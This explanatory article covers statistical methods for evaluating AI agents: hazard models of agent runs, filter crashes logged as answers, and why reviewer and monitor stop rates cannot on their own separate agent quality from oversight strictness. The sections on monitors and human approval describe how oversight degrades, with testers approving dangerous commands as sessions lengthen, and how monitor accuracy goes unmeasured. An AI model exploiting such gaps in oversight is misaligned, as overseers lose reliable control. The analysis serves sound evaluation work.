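A few researchers have applied survival analysis directly to agents' runs. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) based its test on the marshmallow experiment, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for a better reward. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take a small reward, which ended the run, or wait. Agents that waited through all 20 steps received twice as much.

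The study covers 84,540 runs with eight families of models. It gives the share that took the reward early as 17.6%, although its count of 14,025 early claims works out at 16.6%. The remaining runs are right-censored at step 20. Besides drawing Kaplan–Meier curves, Bogdanov and colleagues fitted a discrete-time hazard model, which treats every step of every run as a separate yes-or-no observation. If h is the chance that an agent still waiting takes the reward at a given step, the model is

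**log(h/(1 − h)) = baseline for that step + effects of the run's characteristics**

Telling an agent to act as a child multiplied the odds of taking the reward by 8.65, compared with telling it to act as an adult. Requiring agents to question themselves before each choice raised the odds by 10%. A final success rate would not have shown when agents took the reward. The risk was highest at the start, when 6.2% of agents took it, but the timing differed between models. Claude 3 Haiku's hazard was nearly flat, for instance, while Llama 3.1 8B had a second period of high risk late in the run.

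Taking the reward may not be a failure. The rules allow it, and an agent told to act as a child who craves sweets may be following its instructions well when it gives in. The results show how long agents wait under different prompts, but they don't show how soon agents make a harmful mistake.

The censoring is about as independent as it could be, because every remaining run ends at step 20 whatever the agent is doing. But this fixed endpoint also leaves survival analysis with almost nothing to correct. Few runs left the study early for other reasons (only 15 were invalid), so the Kaplan–Meier estimate at step 20 is the share of agents that never took the small reward. Those agents had also finished the game and collected the larger reward, so "finished" describes them more accurately than "censored".

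A 20-step limit on software repairs would create the same problem as the $3 budget. The limit would apply equally to every run, but there would be no data on what happens after step 20.

### Content-filter crashes recorded as wrong answers

A crash can also go unnoticed if the testing software produces an answer anyway. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found this in Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 58 of these runs, a coordinating agent directed others that browsed the web, read files or wrote code. The model provider's content filter ended 26 of the 58 (45%) by blocking one of the coordinator's routine progress checks. In 25 of those 26, the testing script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

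Each failure in the collection has a label identifying the agent that caused it. In 21 of these 25 runs, an agent other than the coordinator is labeled as the cause. The crashes are not in doubt, because the researchers found them by searching the raw logs for the error. The collection's other 126 runs, which came from a different system, had no such crashes.

The collection contains only failed runs, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. In a test that also included successes, the crashes would affect the rate. Suppose the 58 failures had come from 100 runs and the other 42 had succeeded. The recorded failure rate would be 58%, counting the 26 crashed runs as failures. Without the filter, anywhere from none to all of those 26 might have failed, so the rate would be between 32% and 58%. Dropping them gives 32/74, or 43%.

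The lower end of that range is probably too optimistic. An AI model annotated a sample of the collection and found eight runs in which both a crash of this kind and a separate error contributed to the failure, but no person checked those annotations.

A company that plans to use the same agents with the same provider will have the same filter, so for its purposes the crashes are failures, but they shouldn't count against the agents in a comparison of skill. Rerunning the tasks may not help, because the same text could trigger the filter again. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the agents' own errors separately from runs that the testing software ended.

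### Is the risk of failure constant on longer tasks?

Limits on time and money also restrict the length of the tasks in a test, so testers may want to predict success on longer ones. One simple way is the constant-hazard model that the philosopher Toby Ord applied to AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A constant hazard would make sense if a long task were a chain of steps and failing any step ruined the whole. The 50% horizon h is then the agent's half-life:

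**chance of success = 2^(−t/h)**

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks should therefore succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind in February 2026. A new analysis of METR's data had replaced t/h with (t/h)^k, which lets the hazard change over the course of a task. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is less than 1. The estimates were below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6. The two versions make quite different predictions:

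| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Success if the hazard is constant | Success if k is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 93% | 84% |
| 1/4 | 84% | 74% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% |

Agents therefore seem to do better on very long tasks than the constant-hazard model predicts, and worse on short ones. Predictions far from the horizon remain uncertain. METR found that the version with k and METR's own curve predicted held-out results about equally well, but according to Ord, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is one-twentieth as long under the version with k as under METR's curve.

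These curves also can't show that the risk falls during a task, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) demonstrates. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% chance of failure per hour and the other half carry 60%. The average success rate is 65% on one-hour tasks, 48.5% on two-hour tasks and 39.7% on three-hour tasks. The apparent risk falls from 35% in the first hour to 25% in the second and 18% in the third, although the actual risk is constant within each task. It appears to fall because the safer half accounts for a growing share of the successes as tasks get longer.

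Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes within tasks. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. In the example, the chance of two successes at a one-hour task is (0.9² + 0.4²)/2, or 48.5%, which matches the success rate for two-hour tasks. Two successes at a one-hour task would be more likely than one at a two-hour task if the hazard rose within tasks, and less likely if it fell. The comparison works only if the repeated runs are independent and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

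Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older data set, the results pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models. In the newer one, they pointed to a rising hazard for nine out of ten models, but for none when the analysis used only tasks with measured human times. Zhao's main analysis leaves out runs that ended in a fatal error. Including them made little difference, as the number of models with a apparent rising hazard fell from five to four in the older data set and stayed at nine in the newer one.

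If the hazard does rise, an agent's mistakes may be building up as it works, or human time may be a poor measure of difficulty for an AI model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that difficulty hardly changes as the time a task takes people goes from 2 to 30 minutes, then increases steadily. METR's data can't separate the two explanations because each task has only one length. Zhao suggests testing agents repeatedly on shorter and longer portions of the same task.

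## What can stops by reviewers and monitors say about AI agents in use?

Companies that run AI agents usually know how often someone stops them, and it is tempting to treat this stop rate as a measure of how good the agents are. But it also depends on the reviewer. Let f be the share of tasks that would fail if nobody stopped any, c the share of those failing tasks that the reviewer stops, and a the share of all other tasks that the reviewer stops. Then

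**stop rate = f × c + (1 − f) × a**

A worse agent raises f. A reviewer who pays closer attention raises c, and a stricter one, who stops tasks on weaker suspicion, raises both c and a. In these invented figures, any one of the three changes takes the stop rate from 9.5% to 14%:

| Per 1,000 tasks | Would fail | Of those, stopped | Other tasks stopped | Stop rate | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
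| Starting point | 100 | 50 | 45 | 9.5% | 5% |
| Worse agent | 200 | 100 | 40 | 14% | 10% |
| Stricter reviewer | 100 | 60 | 80 | 14% | 4% |
| Closer attention | 100 | 95 | 45 | 14% | 0.5% |

The observed failure rate helps a little, because it rises with the worse agent and falls in the other two cases. But two figures can't determine three unknowns. If an agent would fail on 140 tasks and a reviewer stops 100 of those and 40 others, the stop rate is again 14% and the observed failure rate is again 4%.

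Reviewers can become less likely to stop a dangerous command as a session goes on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, presumably because the testers had got used to clicking "approve". They weren't working on their own projects, so real users may be more careful.

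The stop rate also depends on what people are asked to approve. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents. This difference in rejection rates does not mean that the agent's plans are 13 times as dangerous as its commands.

### Interruptions in Claude Code

In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic counted interruptions per turn. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without asking for approval more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750.

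Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt the agent because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. The data fit this explanation and others. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings at the time required approval for every action, so new users started out approving each one whether or not they wanted to.

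Longer turns could also explain the increase. Someone who interrupts once in every 20 minutes of the agent's work will interrupt about 5% of one-minute turns and 10% of two-minute turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that a typical prompt led to 12 actions in expert sessions and five in novice ones. The study defines expertise as knowledge of the task, not practice with the tool, so this is only weak evidence that experienced users have longer turns.

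The 5% figure also leaves out actions that users reject at a permission prompt. If a turn has ten prompts and each has an independent 3% chance of being rejected, 26% of turns will include at least one rejection. So new users may intervene more often than experienced ones, even though they interrupt less.

The reasons for interrupting vary a lot:

| Why people interrupted | Share of interruptions |
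|---|---|
| To give missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude, the model that runs the agent, inferred these reasons from the session records, and the list covers only the common ones. We can't get q from the list, because a correction might prevent a serious mistake or just express a style preference. The agent can also continue the same job after a correction, so the final result depends on both the agent and the user.

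The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 11% of its stops, it asked for approval before acting. These pauses hide outcomes, as interruptions do. A new version that asked more questions might be interrupted less often without doing better work. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may be asking at the wrong moments.

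Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The rise in success is evidence that interventions did not fall simply because staff stopped paying attention and let more failures through. It suggests that the agent had improved, but staff may also have learned to give better instructions, or split their work into shorter sessions with fewer interventions in each. The intervention figure is an average over all sessions, while the success rate covers only the hardest tasks. Claude judged each session's difficulty and success.

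A repeat of the study would be hard to compare with the original because, since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans start in "auto mode" by default. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each action instead of the user.

### Alarms that nobody can check

In Anthropic's experiment, the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. This measures c, but a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so we also need to know how often it blocks harmless ones. Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. The 10% figure alone doesn't show whether any of those blocks were correct.

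When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way to proceed or asks the user, so the job continues. Other monitors end the run. Suppose a monitor of that kind had made the 200 stops in the invented set of 1,000 tasks. Its log would fix only one of these four measures:

| Measure | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks without an alarm that finish without failing | 761/800, or 95% |
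| Share of alarms that are right (q) | 0% to 100% |
| Share of failing tasks that the monitor stops (c) | 0% to 84% |
| Share of harmless tasks that the monitor stops (a) | 0% to 21% |

The upper limit is 200/239 for c, if every alarm was right, and 200/961 for a, if every alarm was false. Running the monitor for longer doesn't narrow these ranges.

Researchers avoid the problem by testing a monitor on complete runs. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to spot coding runs that need intervention. They let each run finish without intervention, then used its full record to judge whether it had needed any. The monitor wrongly flagged 13.64% of the runs that needed no intervention. Stopping the flagged runs saved 34% of the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and raised the share of correct outputs from 18.33% to 21.59%.

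Those percentages would fit a test of 120 runs, of which 22 succeeded. The monitor would have stopped 32 runs, including 3 of the 22 successful ones. With so few successes, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate would be about 5% to 33%. If the same monitor had ended those 32 runs in real use, the operator would have seen 19 successes, 69 failures and 32 stops. The false-alarm rate could have been anything from 0% to 63%, depending on how many of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

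An operator can get similar data by running a new monitor silently at first, so that it records its alarms but nobody acts on them. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* recommends this for a hospital warning system before doctors start to receive its alerts. The operator has to accept whatever failures happen in the meantime.

### Medical alerts that prevent what they predict

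Hospitals have the same difficulty with programs that predict complications. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that warns that a patient's blood pressure will become dangerously low within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and a steroid, and the blood pressure stays up. Anyone who compares the warnings with the outcomes will conclude that the program overestimates the risk.

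Suppose the program raises an alert for 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 40 of those 100 would have the complication, as would 20 of the other 900. Treatment prevents 24 of the 40 complications.

| Measure | Without extra treatment | As observed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts followed by the complication | 40/100 = 40% | 16/100 = 16% |
| Share of complications that had an alert | 40/60 = 67% | 16/36 = 44% |
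| Share of patients without an alert who stay well | 880/900 = 98% | 880/900 = 98% |

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, studied this effect in simulations where the program's real accuracy never changed. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed share of complications with an alert was off by about 40% of its true value, and the observed share of alerts followed by the complication was off by about 65%. Results for patients without an alert were unaffected, as in the table above. They warn that a hospital might abandon a working program because it appears to be getting worse.

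Ansari and colleagues correct the figures by adding back the complications that treatment prevented. In the example, they add 24 to the 16 observed among patients with alerts, which restores the 40%. The correction requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works. A hospital may have one because its doctors gave the same treatment to some patients and not others before the program existed. That estimate assumes that the records include everything that influenced the doctors' decisions about whom to treat.

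This correction doesn't work for a monitor that ends every run it flags. The "treatment" is the stop, and the number of failures it prevents is q times the number of stops. So estimating how well the treatment works means estimating q, the quantity we were missing.

Acting on a prediction can also make it look right. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that denies a form of life support to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A patient with a 9% chance doesn't receive it and dies, which appears to confirm the prediction. When the hospital updates the prediction program with such cases, the predicted chance for similar patients falls to zero. An operator who logs every alarm as a failure makes a similar mistake, because the monitor will then seem right every time.

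### When does restarting the agent help?

A monitor with a known false-alarm rate may still not be useful, because its usefulness depends on what happens after the alarm. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) makes this point about hospital alerts and suggests a randomised trial that suppresses the alerts for one group of patients.

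Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, work it out for monitors that respond to an alarm by restarting the agent from scratch. Let r be the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds within the remaining budget. A restart gains a success when the old attempt would have failed and the new one succeeds, and loses one when the old attempt would have succeeded and the new one fails. In the symbols used above,

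**change in success rate = f × c × r − (1 − f) × a × (1 − r)**

Suppose half of all attempts would fail, and the monitor flags 90% of those and 10% of the others, so it is right 90% of the time. Restarting the flagged attempts then changes the success rate by 0.5r − 0.05, where r is the success rate of fresh attempts. With the same monitor accuracy, restarting lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if fresh attempts never succeed, makes no difference if 10% of them succeed, and raises it by 35 points if 80% succeed. The formula assumes that the monitor uses none of the agent's budget and that the fresh attempt is independent of the old one.

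Jain and Vedam also ran agents 194 times on 19 issues from SymPy, a mathematics program. They checked the agent's work after every action, so they knew when each run first reached a correct solution. In the first 70 runs, two models each attempted seven issues five times, with a limit of 30 model calls per run. From these runs, they calculated what would have happened if the agent had restarted after 16 calls without success.

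Restarting raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate by 2.29 percentage points, from 82.86% to 85.14%. The whole gain came from one failed attempt at one of the seven issues. Luna's other four attempts at that issue succeeded within nine calls. Replacing the failed attempt with a fresh one, which had an estimated 4/5 chance of success, adds 1/7 × 1/5 × 4/5, or 2.29 points. The same rule lowered the success rate of the other model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, by 42.29 points, because many of its successes came after the 16th call. When Jain and Vedam added 12 more issues for Luna, the change in its success rate became −0.21 points, with an interval from −4.21 to 2.53.

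They then checked whether the data could show that restarting was better or worse than continuing for a given issue and model, at six points in the run. A comparison met their standard if the confidence intervals for the two success rates didn't overlap after adjusting for the 156 comparisons made. At least one attempt was still running in 103 of these comparisons, and none of the 103 met the standard.

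That result is very weak evidence about restarting, because five attempts on each side were too few to pass the test, whatever their outcomes. By Jain and Vedam's formula, five successes out of five give an interval from 15% to 100%, and no successes out of five give one from 0% to 85%. Passing would take 14 attempts on each side, even if every fresh attempt succeeded and every continued one failed. Jain and Vedam acknowledge that their data are too sparse for such a strict rule.

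Another of their experiments shows that a stop rate can fall without the agent getting better at its task. On four hard issues, 18 of 20 runs ended because the agent gave three invalid responses in a row. In the next 20 runs, the researchers cleared the conversation at that point and let the agent continue with its edited files. None of these runs ended because of invalid responses, but all 20 ran out of calls without solving the issue, whereas one of the original 20 had succeeded. The average cost per run rose by 57%.

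### What to log

An operator who wants to estimate the failure rate later has to collect the right information at the time of each stop:

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The time of the stop and the stage reached | Estimating the risk that was still ahead |
| The reason for the stop | Separating alarm from convenience |
| The monitor's score at every step, including in runs that continue | Comparing stopped runs with similar ones that continued |
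| Who or what made the decision, with the monitor's version and threshold | Comparing strict and lenient reviewers, if the operator assigns tasks at random |
| The full state of the run | Rerunning a random sample of stopped runs |
| Later fixes by people | Finding failures that appeared after the run ended |

Reviewers should give their reason when they stop a run, before they learn more about it. Otherwise they may call a stop a precaution only after finding a problem. A short fixed list of reasons with room for a comment is probably enough.

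Weighting depends on runs that reached the same monitor score as a stopped run but continued because a reviewer overruled the monitor. If operators saved the score only when the monitor raised an alarm, they would know that a stopped run scored 85 but couldn't find the runs that also reached 85 and continued.

Later fixes matter because a run can look successful and still have failed. In its June study, Anthropic judged success from session records, using evidence such as passing tests and the user's comments. It could not see whether people went on to use the code or threw it away. An operator who links each run to later corrections can count a run as failed if its work was repaired the following week. For a stopped run, the fixes show how much damage the agent had already done, but not what it would have done next.

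The log should also record when a user gave up. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those with novice users ended in failure with no code written, which Anthropic calls being abandoned, compared with 5% to 7% for other users. Some of these sessions might have succeeded if the user had kept going, so counting them all as the agent's failures would overstate how often it fails with novices.

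### A month of mostly trivial stops

Suppose an agent does 10,000 jobs in a month, and "failure" means a harmful action such as deleting a customer's records. The agent fails on 120 jobs, and people or monitors stop another 1,500 for these reasons:

| Reason | Stops |
|---|---|
| The user had enough help or took over | 600 |
| The user changed the request | 300 |
| The agent was slow or stuck | 350 |
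| A monitor raised an alarm | 150 |
| A reviewer feared harm | 100 |

The observed failure rate is 1.2%. With no assumption about the stopped jobs, the rate without interruptions is between 1.2% and 16.2%. Most of that range comes from 1,250 stops in the first three groups that had nothing to do with danger. If users made twice as many of these stops the next month and the other counts stayed the same, the upper limit would rise to 28.7%.

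A user who changes the request after ten minutes may accidentally prevent a failure that the agent would have caused after twenty. It is therefore more believable that the 1,250 jobs would have failed as often as the jobs that nobody stopped (120/8,500, or 1.4%) than that none of them would have failed. This adds about 18 failures and gives a range of 1.4% to 3.9%. Assuming no failures among the 1,250 jobs would lower the upper limit to 3.7%.

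The stated reasons may sometimes be wrong, since a user who says that the agent was slow may also have been worried about what it was doing. If 5% of the stops labeled trivial involved such a worry, and all of those jobs might have failed, the upper limit would be 4.5%. The operator can check by rerunning a random 60 of the 1,250 jobs. If none fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate of the 1,250 is about 5%, whether or not the stated reasons are accurate.

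Rerunning the other 250 stopped cases would be more useful. If the operator reruns 60 of them, chosen at random, and 15 fail, the 95% interval for their failure rate is 16% to 37%, or 39 to 93 failures among the 250. Adding the 120 observed failures and the estimated 18 from the trivial stops gives a failure rate of 1.8% to 2.3% if no case had been stopped. This range does not include sampling error in the 120 or the 18.
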